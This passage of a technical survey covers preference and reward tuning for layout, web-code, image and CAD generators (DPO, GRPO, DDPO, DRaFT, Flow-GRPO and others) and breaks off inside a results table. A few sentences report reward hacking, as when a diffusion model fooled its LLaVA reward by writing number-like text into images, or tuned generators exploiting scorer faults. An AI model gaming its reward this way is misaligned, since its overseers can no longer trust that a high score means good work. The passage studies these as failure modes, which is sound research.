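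$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The policy's probabilities now replace the reward model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1 between two designs means the odds between them change by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A design's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so in a 200-token design this takes a change of only about 5% per token.

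DPO suits revisions made in code particularly well. If a designer's version differs from the original only in the size of the total, the code before that edit is identical in both versions and cancels out of the loss, so training concentrates on the edit and what follows it. Revisions made in a design program don't have this advantage because they have no underlying code.

However, the loss depends only on the relative probability of the two designs, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability goes to designs that nobody has compared. Fixed pairs also go out of date as the policy changes.

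The loss for ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) is

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y^+) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y^+)}{1-p(y^+)} - \log\frac{p(y^-)}{1-p(y^-)}\right)$$

where $p(y)$ is the policy's average probability per token (the geometric mean), and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. The first term imitates the preferred design, and the second raises its odds relative to the rejected one. With no reference model in the formula, ORPO doesn't aim for $\pi^*$. The imitation term is all that holds the policy in place, so the preferred designs have to be good in themselves. If both screens in a pair are poor, the generator still learns to copy the less bad one. The Apple researchers, who used ORPO, reduced this risk by taking only top-scoring pages as the preferred ones.

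The table compares what the five methods need.

| Method | Data | Models in memory | Sampling | When it suits design work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | prompts and a reward model | generator, reward model | n designs per request | the team can't change the generator |
| PPO | prompts and a reward model | policy, reference, reward model, value network | new designs throughout training | a half-finished design already shows how it will turn out |
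| GRPO | prompts and a reward model | policy, reference, reward model | several new designs per prompt throughout training | rendering is cheap enough to score every design |
| DPO | preference pairs | policy, reference | none during training | the team has pairs in code, especially revisions |
| ORPO | preference pairs with good winners | policy | none during training | memory is short |

A team can reduce some of these demands by getting the reward from a browser or a remote model, which takes up no training memory. With DPO, the team can also compute and store the reference model's probabilities before training.

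### AesthetiQ: preferences from a general-purpose judge

Layouts are a manageable test case because they need only a few tokens per element. In *AesthetiQ*, Patnaik, Jain and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to layouts at Adobe. Their generator receives a canvas and its texts, images and shapes, then writes four tokens for each element, giving the centre, width and height of its box on a scale of 224 steps. They argue that imitating existing layouts is a poor way to train the generator, because it treats a box that is one step off as completely wrong and penalises attractive alternatives to the original layout.

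The researchers first trained the generator on 80,000 templates from an online design platform. They then used Crello, a public dataset of 23,302 templates for banners, social media posts and similar formats, with 75% of the training data for imitation and 25% for DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. For each training pair, VILA-7B, an open vision-language model, rather than a person, chose the better of two rendered layouts. About half of the comparisons paired a generated layout with the designer's original, and the rest paired two generated layouts. A filter removed layouts with unusually poor alignment or too much overlap between elements.

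The table shows the effect of adding DPO and the filter to generators already trained on the 80,000 templates. The match is the average overlap between the generated boxes and the designer's, in percent. The win rate is how often VILA-7B chose the generated layout over the designer's original.

| Generator size (parameters) | Match before | Match after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
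| 1 billion | 24.0 | 22.9 | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 2 billion | 27.1 | 28.2 | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| 4 billion | 36.6 | 38.2 | 11.3% | 14.7% |
| 8 billion | 40.8 | 42.8 | 16.1% | 17.2% |

LayoutNUWA, the best earlier system in the comparison, had a match of 25.7 and a win rate of 5.6%. The largest generator was far ahead of it before any preference tuning, and DPO added little to that lead. The gain in win rate from DPO was about 21 of 1,971 test layouts, which could be due to chance. The 4-billion-parameter generator improved more clearly.

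The smallest model got worse, which Patnaik and colleagues attribute to its difficulty producing good layouts in the first place. A preference between two bad layouts provides little useful training signal for DPO. The filter helps for a similar reason, and without it DPO lowered the match at all four model sizes. Using 40% of the data for DPO gave slightly better results than using 25%, but using all of it gave a match of 40.1 and a win rate of 15.1%, both worse than with imitation alone.

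VILA-7B both supplied the preferences and graded the result, so the generator may partly have learned that model's quirks. In a separate study, 22 volunteers chose among layouts from four systems, picking AesthetiQ's 78% of the time and LayoutNUWA's 19%. But this study didn't include the generator without DPO, so it shows that the system as a whole is better than its predecessors, not whether the preference tuning helped.

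Changing the judge provides better evidence. GPT-4o agreed with the volunteers 88.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% for VILA-7B. When GPT-4o supplied the training preferences, the win rate rose from 14.3% to 15.7% as judged by GPT-4o, and from 17.2% to 19.4% as judged by VILA-7B. The second increase can't come from learning VILA-7B's quirks, because VILA-7B had no part in that training. A judge that agrees more with people seems to produce a better generator.

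DPO made the layouts more varied, although a small $\beta$ might lead one to expect the opposite. The average overlap between two layouts generated for the same content fell from 72.4% to 67.6%. Imitation had taught the generator one layout for each set of elements, and training on preferences may have weakened its tendency to reproduce that layout.

### Uni-Layout: a margin that depends on the evaluator

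Lu and colleagues used the layout evaluator they had trained on expert labels to tune a generator, which also started from LLaVA. The generator handles four kinds of task, from plain document pages to posters where both the background and the text are given. The basic training took about five days on eight H100 GPUs, and the preference tuning took another 50 hours.

In the tuning stage, the generator writes two layouts for a prompt, and the evaluator estimates the probability that each would qualify. The higher-scoring layout becomes the preferred one. Plain DPO would then ignore how far apart the scores were. The researchers subtract a margin inside the DPO loss:

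$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta - f(\delta)\big), \qquad f(\delta) = e^{\delta} - e^{-\delta}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the expression inside the brackets of the DPO loss, and $\delta$ is the difference between the evaluator's two probabilities. If the evaluator gives two posters 0.55 and 0.50, the margin is 0.1. If it gives them 0.95 and 0.15, the margin is 1.8, and training pushes the generator's probabilities for the two posters much further apart. A near-tie, which the evaluator may well have got wrong, has less influence.

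| Version of the generator | Average evaluator score |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.610 |
| Fixed margin of 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 0.667 |
| Fixed margin of 1.5 | 0.674 |
| Fixed margin of 2 | 0.658 |
| Margin based on the evaluator's scores | 0.702 |

The evaluator that produced these scores also guided the training, so a method that followed it more closely would score higher even if its layouts were no better. Human evaluators passed 67.4% of the final generator's layouts, compared with 62.6% for the best specialised systems. Lu and colleagues don't say who these evaluators were, and they report no human pass rates for plain DPO or the fixed margins. The human ratings therefore support the finished system, but the evidence that the varying margin helps comes only from the evaluator used in training.

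The comparison also includes a LLaVA model trained on the same four tasks. This model seems close to the generator before preference tuning, and it had an evaluator score of 0.422 and a human pass rate of 40.3%. If it is a fair starting point, plain DPO produced about two-thirds of the improvement in evaluator score, and adding the varying margin produced the rest.

That would be a much larger gain than AesthetiQ's. The two systems differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but Uni-Layout had a weaker starting point and a judge trained on expert labels for this task.

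### One score for thousands of tokens

A layout may need fewer than a hundred tokens, while the code of a web page can run to many thousands. GRPO still gives the whole page one advantage, so if a checkout page scores above its group's average, even a poor choice, such as the line that sets the total in grey, becomes more probable. Over many pages these errors partly cancel, because the same line also appears in pages that score below average. But this takes many samples, and each one has to be generated and rendered.

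One response is to put more information into the score. *ScreenCoder* (2025), which turns screenshots into web code, adds up separate scores for matching blocks, matching text and position. *WebUIProof* (2026) combines a visual score, the success rate of an agent that operates the page, a small bonus for richer code and a penalty term. A page that is good in only one respect is less likely to score well under these rewards, but both systems still combine the parts into one number before using them in training. *UniCoder* (2026) instead compares individual elements by reading attributes such as colours, text labels and layout styles from the code. It requires a reference design and concentrates on reproducing static pictures.

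Another response is to trace each fault to the code that caused it. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) notes that common PPO software applies the KL penalty at every token but gives the reward only at the last one. Its method maps problems reported by a code checker or simulator to the responsible tokens. When it can't locate the cause, as with a failed unit test, it spreads the penalty for the fault evenly over the code.

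*Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback* (Dong, 2026) does the same for visible faults in charts, slides and web pages. Software records which HTML element produced each region of the page, and a detector marks regions with problems such as clipped or overlapping text. A second copy of the generator, which also receives the screenshot or a list of its faults, rescores each token of the original code. Training moves the generator towards this copy, with extra weight on the elements that overlap a fault. An ordinary GRPO term rewards the page as a whole.

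On charts, this raised the overall score from 67.9 to 78.6, compared with 76.2 for GRPO alone. Across charts, web pages and slides, it beat GRPO by at least 2.4 points. That comparison tests the informed copy and the extra weights together, so it doesn't show how much the tracing contributed. The chart and web tests measured how closely the output matched a given picture, which is easier to measure than whether a designer would like it.

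Kaduri and colleagues don't need a fault detector because they render the drawing after every command. The command's reward is the change in similarity to the target picture. If a new shape raises similarity from 0.40 to 0.55, the reward is 0.15. If the next shape covers part of it and similarity drops to 0.50, the reward for that command is -0.05. Earlier tokens also receive part of each reward. That part shrinks by 10% per token, so a token 20 places earlier receives about 12%. The researchers add these local rewards to the usual GRPO advantage.

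| Training | Similarity, illustrations | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | 85.5 | 11,300 |
| GRPO with the final score only | 92.9 | 5,700 |
| Local rewards only | 95.9 | 3,500 |
| Both | 97.5 | 2,500 |

People preferred the drawings from the combined method to those from ordinary GRPO 74% of the time. The extra rendering takes up about half of each training step, but the method was still ahead after equal training time. This comparison is the clearest evidence that finer credit helps, because the versions share a starting model and differ mainly in the reward.

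Applying the idea to web pages, which Kaduri and colleagues leave to future work, would be harder. Each drawing command adds something visible, but a style rule at the top of a page changes nothing until the elements it applies to appear. A prompt such as "checkout screen for a small shoe shop" also has no target picture, so a reward model would have to score half-finished pages, which look different from the finished ones it was trained on.

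*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* describes WebCatalyst, a system that runs the generated page to decide how much weight each token gets in training. When an automated user performs an action successfully, the browser reports which JavaScript functions ran. If the page scored above its group, the tokens of the function that carried out the action get 1.5 times the normal weight, and those of the function that called it get 1.45 times. If the page scored below its group, the same tokens get reduced weight, so that training doesn't penalize working code for faults elsewhere. The system ignores failed actions because the cause may be code that the generator never wrote.

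Adding this to an otherwise identical setup raised the total score on browser games from 70.3 to 75.3. On conventional web pages, accuracy barely changed, from 56.8% to 56.9%, but training reached that level after about 30 steps instead of about 70, so finer credit seems to save computing time there. The method traces only JavaScript, so layout and style code gets no direct credit.

With local rewards, a generator could earn credit for promising intermediate steps and still produce a poor page. WebCatalyst guards against this by rescaling the weights so that the average advantage over the page stays the same. *WebCoder* (2026), which trains an agent that builds websites over many steps, similarly lets the final reward set the total credit and only moves credit between parts of the run according to how the project changes.

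All of these methods use a target picture, a fault detector or a running program to find the responsible code. A reward model trained on designers' choices doesn't locate that code, but sketched annotations do, because each remark is linked to a page element. The Apple researchers used these links only to guide repairs, but the same links could replace the automatic detector in Dong's method. A remark that a total is hard to find would then count most for the lines of code that draw the total.

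## Tuning diffusion and flow generators

PPO, GRPO, DPO and ORPO all use the probability a generator assigns to a design. For a page of code, this is the product of its token probabilities. A diffusion model has no comparable probability for a finished image, so researchers needed other ways to tune image generators on people's judgements.

### Why a finished picture has no usable probability

A diffusion model starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and reaches the finished picture, $x_0$, in $T$ steps. At each step a network predicts the average of the next, slightly cleaner picture, and the sampler adds a little fresh noise to that average:

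$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\; \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $\mu_\theta$ is the predicted average and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of noise. The probability of a single step is easy to calculate, because it depends only on the distance between $x_{t-1}$ and the predicted average. The probability of the finished picture is much harder:

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

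A poster could have come from any series of noisy pictures that ends in it, so its probability is an integral over all of those series, which nobody can calculate for a real generator. Token sequences avoid this problem because the model can produce each one only by writing its tokens in order. Without a picture's probability, PPO and GRPO cannot compute the ratio of its new value to its old one, and DPO cannot compare the policy with the reference model. Best-of-n sampling still works because it uses no probabilities.

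### Imitating the better pictures

The first large attempt avoided reinforcement learning. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, generated 27,528 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, from simple prompts that specified a number, a colour or a background. Labellers marked each image as good or bad depending on whether it matched the prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the marks. The researchers then trained the generator to minimise

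$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[-r(x,c)\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big]$$

The first term trains the generator to imitate generated pictures in proportion to their reward. The second continues ordinary pretraining so that the generator doesn't forget what natural pictures look like. The denoising error replaces the unknown $-\log p_\theta$. This error is the squared difference between the known noise $\epsilon$ added to a picture and the network's prediction of that noise.

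Nine raters compared the tuned and original generators on each of 120 prompts. On half of the prompts, at least seven raters found that the tuned generator's pictures matched the text better. Picture quality fell somewhat, with FID rising from 13.97 to 16.76. Training on the human-labelled pictures alone raised FID to 26.59, so the additional training data prevented most of the loss in quality.

Best-of-n compared well with this method. Lee and colleagues had the original generator make 16 pictures per prompt and kept the four with the highest rewards. The tuned generator won a clear majority of votes on match to the prompt in 20% of comparisons, and the selected pictures did in 10%. On picture quality, the figures were 3% and 20%.

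### Treating each denoising step as an action

Reward weighting optimises the reward only very approximately, as Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, because the denoising error gives only a bound on the probability. Their algorithm, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), uses the exact probabilities of the individual steps. The policy sees a noisy picture, and its action is to produce the next, cleaner one. It earns nothing until the picture is finished and the reward model scores it. The gradient of the expected reward is then

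$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

Suppose the generator makes several posters for a shoe shop's sale, and one scores above the average for that prompt. At each of that poster's 50 steps, DDPO moves the predicted mean towards the noisy picture that the sampler produced. For a poster that scores below average, it moves the predicted means away from those pictures. Every step gets the same credit, as every token on a web page does under GRPO. To reuse a batch for several updates, DDPO limits the ratio of new to old step probabilities as PPO does, but with a range of 0.0001 instead of the 0.2 typical for text.

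Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three rewards: a small file size, a large file size, and the score of an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. DDPO reached higher rewards than repeated reward weighting on all three. For the prompt "wolf", tuning on 20,000 scored pictures raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.63 on a ten-point scale.

In another experiment, the vision-language model LLaVA described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. The original generator never produced a dolphin riding a bike, but it learned to do so from training on related prompts. Training on that prompt alone would probably have failed, because no picture would have received a useful reward. Nearly all of the generator's pictures also became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not explicitly favor that style. On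 prompts that specified a number of animals, the generator learned to fool LLaVA by writing something like the number into the picture, as in an image of eight turtles with the words "sixx ttutttas".

The shared weakness of these experiments is the lack of a KL penalty. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a similar algorithm at the same time and added one. The true penalty would compare the distributions of finished pictures, which nobody can calculate, but Fan and colleagues proved that it never exceeds the sum of the penalties for the individual steps. DPOK therefore maximises

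$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0, c) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\big)\right]$$

Both distributions in each term are bell curves of the same width, so the term reduces to $\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2 / 2\sigma_t^2$. The penalty therefore measures how far the tuned network's prediction has moved from the reference model's on the same noisy picture.

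Fan and colleagues used ImageReward, the scorer by Xu and colleagues, to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Training prompts | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic score before | Aesthetic score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 everyday captions | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| 183 test prompts for image generators | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

Training did not use the aesthetic score, so its stability suggests that the pictures did not deteriorate. In separate tests on four single prompts, eight raters preferred the results of reinforcement learning to those of reward-weighted imitation with its own KL penalty, for both match to the prompt and picture quality. In a result relevant to advertising, the original generator tended to produce pictures related to the whiskey brand for the prompt "Four roses", while the tuned one produced flowers.

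It is less clear how much the KL penalty helps. On the prompt "A green colored rabbit", leaving it out led to oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. But Black and colleagues ran DDPO without any penalty on Fan and colleagues' prompts and reported higher scores than DPOK on all four. They trained one model for all the prompts, while DPOK used a separate model for each, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. The aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" also began to drop within 25,000 scored pictures. In their main experiments, Black and colleagues handled such deterioration by looking at the pictures and choosing the last version of the model before they got worse. A team without a KL penalty would need to do the same.

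### Following the reward model's gradient

DDPO uses only the reward model's score. But most reward models are neural networks, so their gradients can also show how to change each pixel to raise the score. This is practical with a diffusion model because it produces a picture directly. When a generator writes code instead, a browser has to render the picture, which blocks the gradient.

Xu and colleagues introduced the first such method, ReFL (reward feedback learning), alongside ImageReward in April 2023, a month before DDPO. At any step, the network's guess of the noise can serve to predict the finished picture in one jump:

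$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\alpha_t}$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the guessed noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ now give the shares of picture and noise in $x_t$. Over 40 steps, ImageReward's scores for these predictions were uniformly low until about step 15 and distinguished good pictures from bad ones reliably only after step 30. ReFL therefore denoises normally up to a random point in the last ten steps, jumps to the predicted picture, scores it and passes the gradient back through that one jump. It alternates these updates with ordinary pretraining to slow overfitting.

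On 466 prompts from real users, people preferred ReFL's pictures to those of the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons. Lee and colleagues' reward weighting won only 39.5%, so it made the generator worse. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because reward weighting still imitates poor pictures, though with a small weight, and even the best pictures available for a difficult prompt may be poor. The result is compatible with the method's earlier success on simple prompts about colours and numbers, but it suggests that the method won't transfer well to designers' briefs.

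Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, extended the idea with DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), which completes the denoising, scores the finished picture, and passes the gradient back through the last $K$ steps. The full chain had 50 steps, but the gradients grew explosively as $K$ increased, and results worsened beyond ten steps. Using only the last step gave the most improvement per unit of computing time. Training through that one step still changes the whole process, because the same network weights are used at every step.

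Xu and colleagues had reported the opposite, that training on the last step alone was very unstable. The results may differ because Clark and colleagues froze the original network and trained only a small set of added weights, known as LoRA.

DRaFT-LV steadies the gradient by adding fresh noise to the finished picture, removing it in one step and scoring the result. Doing this twice per picture made training about twice as efficient as the single-step version, for about 10% more computing. On the aesthetic score, the researchers report that it was more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. They compared it with rerun results from DDPO's developers because the original results came from faulty code.

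A larger run combined scores from PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor. The tuned generator almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original did so less than half the time. But the tuned generator sometimes produced detailed pictures even when the prompt called for a simpler style, which would be a serious fault in a generator of icons or minimalist posters.

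Multiplying the LoRA weights by a number below 1 is a partial remedy. It moves the generator back towards its original behaviour without retraining, and Clark and colleagues found it more effective against overfitting to the reward than a KL penalty or early stopping. A team can also train separate LoRA weights for two scorers and mix them afterwards.

These methods require a reward with a gradient, which a person's verdict or a browser test result doesn't have. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes a workaround in which a second network learns to imitate such a reward and supplies the gradient. The generator can then exploit errors in the imitation as well as any faults in the original reward.

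### Learning from pairs of pictures

Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, brings DPO to diffusion models by replacing each unknown probability with a bound based on the denoising error. For a picture $x$ with added noise $\epsilon$, let

$$d(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c, t)\|^2$$

This is negative when the tuned network denoises the picture better than the reference model does. The loss for a pair is

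$$L = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta'\,[\,d(x^+) - d(x^-)\,]\big)$$

where $\beta'$ combines the usual $\beta$ with the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Training begins with two identical networks, so both differences are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the network's error then falls by 0.002 on the preferred poster and rises by 0.003 on the rejected one. With $\beta' = 200$, the loss drops to 0.31.

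The method seems well suited to revisions made in a design program, because it needs only the images from before and after each revision. If training adds the same noise to both images, the errors in unedited areas should largely cancel.

Gong and colleagues object that DPO needs a clear winner in each pair, but there may not be one when each version is better on a different criterion. The loss can also fall while the network gets worse at both pictures, which is a general weakness of DPO.

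### Adding randomness to flow models

Many newer image generators are flow models. They learn a velocity $v$, which gives the direction and speed at which a noisy picture should change, and follow it from noise at time $s = 0$ to a finished picture at $s = 1$:

$$z_{s+\Delta} = z_s + v\,\Delta$$

This leaves nothing to chance after the initial noise. A step has only one possible outcome, so there is no spread of step probabilities for DDPO's formula to work with, and the policy cannot try alternatives along the way. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, solve this by adding noise to each step along with a correction:

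$$z_{s+\Delta} = z_s + \Big(v + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, g\Big)\Delta + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta}\;\epsilon, \qquad g = \frac{s\,v - z_s}{1 - s}$$

The noise $\epsilon$ scatters the pictures, and $g$ moves them back towards more probable ones. When the steps are small, these effects balance, so the random sampler produces the same range of pictures as the original. Each step is now drawn from a bell curve, so its probability can be calculated, and GRPO can apply a picture's advantage to every step that led to it.

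*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) reports Flow-GRPO's results on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right number, colour and position.

| Generator | Overall | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| The same after Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Flow-GRPO used GenEval's own rules as the reward for this run. The table therefore shows how well the algorithm can optimise a programmatic check, not whether people prefer the resulting pictures. For posters, though, being able to put things where the brief asks is valuable in itself.

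Gong and colleagues criticise GRPO-based methods for often learning more slowly than methods that use the reward's gradient, but research in this direction has continued. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) concentrates on DDPO and GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), an October survey, presents PPO and GRPO as the algorithms for tuning a denoising policy, with the reward still given at the last step. The survey describes automated, checkable rewards as a more natural fit for diffusion models than human feedback. It covers methods from research papers, so it doesn't show which ones the commercial image generators of 2026 use.

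### One reward model for four editing tasks

Gong and colleagues at ByteDance used OneReward to build Seedream 3.0 Fill, an image editor for tasks close to design practice. The user marks an area of a picture, and the editor fills it with something new, adds text, removes an object or extends the picture beyond its edges. A designer might use it to turn a square product photograph into a tall poster.

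Filling a marked area and removing an object from it have conflicting goals, since a new object there means that filling succeeded but removal failed. One reward model can handle both tasks because its prompt names the task. The model compares two edits instead of scoring each alone, because the unchanged background would dominate a single score.

Each training round works like ReFL with a comparison added. The reference model produces a complete edit, while the policy denoises its own version up to a random late step and jumps to the result. The reward model then gives the probability $P_{\text{yes}}$ that the policy's version is better on the criterion in question. The loss is

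$$L = \max(0,\; \lambda - P_{\text{yes}})$$

averaged over the criteria for that task. Once the probability reaches the ceiling $\lambda$, the pair has no further effect, which reduces the incentive to exploit the reward model. A variant replaces the fixed reference model with a running average of the policy's own weights. This saves memory and keeps the comparison difficult as the policy improves.

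Forty people judged whether edits were usable, on a test set of 430 images.

| Task | Seedream 3.0 Fill | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Filling an area | 69.0% | 52.1% (Higgsfield) |
| Extending a picture, with a prompt | 64.7% | 63.1% (Ideogram) |
| Extending a picture, without a prompt | 87.5% | 73.7% (Ideogram) |
| Removing an object | 82.2% | 74.0% (Adobe Photoshop) |

The editor also rendered text correctly 70.7% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the next best. But it scored below every competitor at matching the style of the surrounding picture, on both kinds of extension. A designer working within a brand's established look might care more about matching style than about the overall rate.

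The table compares whole products, so much of the lead could come from the underlying generator. A separate comparison with the untuned Seedream model is better evidence that the tuning helped. People rated the tuned version better more often than worse on every task, even though it had no supervised fine-tuning for individual tasks.

### Steering without retraining

A team can also leave the generator's weights unchanged and correct its designs while it generates them. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Censored Sampling for Topology Design*, did this for structural parts such as brackets. Topology design means deciding where to put material so that a part carries its load without unnecessary weight. They started with TopoDiff, an existing diffusion model that generates such parts from a description of the loads and supports. TopoDiff was already guided automatically towards stiff, connected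 shapes, but some of its parts still failed to reach their supports or included disconnected pieces of material.

People marked generated parts as valid or invalid for each of these two faults. A session took less than two minutes and usually produced more than 20 labels, and the labelled sets often contained fewer than 100 parts. The researchers added different amounts of noise to the labelled parts and trained a small classifier for each fault on the noisy versions, so that it could judge a part while the generator was still drawing it. At each step, the classifier then shifts the predicted average:

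$$\mu_t' = \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) + \lambda\, \Sigma_t\, \nabla_{x_t} \log R(x_t, t)$$

Here $R$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the part is valid, $\Sigma_t$ is the variance of the step, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. The gradient gives the direction of change to the unfinished part that would raise that probability fastest. Guidance against floating material starts only in the later steps because the classifier cannot detect it under heavy noise.

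Kim and colleagues tested the method on 100 combinations of loads and supports, with three parts for each. A human evaluator found support faults in 48.3% of TopoDiff's parts and 31.3% of the guided ones. After a second round of labels, on guided parts, the rate was 28.7%, a difference within the error margins. Floating material became slightly more common after the first round, at 7.3%, and fell to 4.7% after the second. Fewer than 100 labels can therefore remove a good share of an obvious fault, but more than a quarter of the parts still didn't meet their supports properly, so an engineer would have to check every part.

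Steering works less well with a general quality score. Black and colleagues compared DDPO with universal guidance, which applies an ordinary scorer to the predicted finished picture at every step, so the scorer needs no training on noisy images. On the "wolf" prompt, guidance raised the aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.14, while DDPO raised it to 6.63. Guidance also took almost two minutes per picture, compared with four seconds for the tuned generator. At that speed, generating DDPO's 20,000 training pictures would take about 22 hours on one chip, which is roughly the extra time that guidance needs for 700 pictures. Updating the weights makes tuning take longer, but a busy service would soon save more time than it spent on tuning. A small classifier like Kim and colleagues' should slow generation much less than universal guidance does.

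Steering is therefore the better choice when the fault is easy to recognise, labels are scarce and the team makes relatively few designs. It also suits requirements that change from job to job, because a team can switch a classifier on or off without maintaining several generators. But it requires access to the sampling process, which rules out most generators available only as online services.

### Choosing a method

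| Method | Main cost | Needs the reward's gradient? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weighting | one large batch of generated pictures | no | imitates mediocre pictures and loses picture quality |
| DDPO, DPOK | tens of thousands of newly generated and scored pictures | no | drifts towards a style the scorer happens to favour |
| ReFL, DRaFT | memory for gradients through the scorer and a late step | yes | exploits the scorer's faults quickly, and pictures become alike |
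| Diffusion-DPO | collecting pairs; two networks in memory | no, and needs no reward model | learns little from pairs without a clear winner |
| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | a group of new pictures for every prompt | no | learns slowly |
| Steering | extra computing for every picture | yes, from a classifier or scorer | leaves many faults in place and misses unlabelled ones |

For a poster generator with a neural scorer, DRaFT with LoRA weights is probably the best first attempt. It is fast, and the team can scale down the LoRA weights afterwards if the posters become too ornate. Because training is fast, a flawed scorer will also degrade the posters sooner, so someone should check the images throughout training. When the reward comes from a structural solver or another program without a usable gradient, DDPO or its GRPO-based successors fit better, since they need only the reward value.

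## Rewarding what a viewer cannot see: designs that must work

A reward model that scores only screenshots can't detect a "Pay" button that doesn't work, and other kinds of design have hidden faults too. An engineering drawing can look correct until someone changes one dimension and the rest shifts out of place. A molecule can look sensible even though no chemist could make it. To catch such faults, a team can get the reward from a program that tests the design.

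### Drawings that survive a change

Most manufactured parts begin as a flat engineering sketch of points, lines, arcs and circles, which a CAD (computer-aided design) program then extends or rotates into a solid. The engineer adds rules to the sketch, called constraints, such as "these two lines are parallel" or "this circle has a radius of 5 mm". When someone later changes a dimension, a program called a constraint solver adjusts the rest of the sketch so that every rule still holds. Design intent is how the engineer expects the sketch to behave when this happens. For example, if someone widens a mounting plate that has a hole in the middle, the hole should probably stay in the middle.

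*Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (Casey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Autodesk on a generator that adds constraints to an existing sketch. An under-constrained sketch has too few constraints, so parts of it can still move freely, while an over-constrained sketch has too many, which may conflict and make it impossible to edit. A sketch is fully constrained when every point and curve has a definite position. Even then, the constraints may have changed the sketch's shape, so the researchers also test whether it is stable. They divide the sketch into a four-by-four grid and call it unstable if solving the constraints moves anything into a different cell.

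Their starting generator, Vitruvion, learned from 2.8 million sketches made by users of a CAD program. Only 8% of those sketches were fully constrained, and the generator reproduced this low rate, fully constraining about 9% of the sketches it received.

From here the method follows RLHF, except that the feedback comes from a solver instead of people. The solver in Autodesk's Fusion program applies the generated constraints, usually in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The reward for a valid sketch is the fraction of its curves that are fully constrained plus the fraction of its points that are, minus 0.25 if the sketch is unstable. An over-constrained or unsolvable sketch gets −1, and other failures get −0.5. The solver also adds the constraints one at a time to find which ones cause problems, and training penalises the tokens for those constraints directly.

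Casey and colleagues first fine-tuned Vitruvion on sketches that had passed all the solver's tests, then compared five ways of using the feedback. Expert iteration fine-tunes the generator on its own successful attempts, much as RAFT does. Iterative DPO pairs a fully constrained attempt with a failed one for the same sketch. The other three are GRPO and two similar reinforcement learning algorithms, RLOO and ReMax. RLOO leaves the attempt being scored out of the group average, and ReMax compares the attempt with the output the generator produces when it always picks the most probable token.

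In the table, a success is a sketch that is fully constrained, solvable, stable and not over-constrained. The last column shows how often an attempt differed from the other seven for the same sketch.

| Training | Fully constrained | Success on one attempt | At least one success in eight | Different from the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitruvion | 8.9% | 8.5% | 20.5% | 65.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.2% | 33.3% | 42.6% | 46.7% |
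| Iterative DPO | 64.9% | 59.4% | 68.3% | 52.8% |
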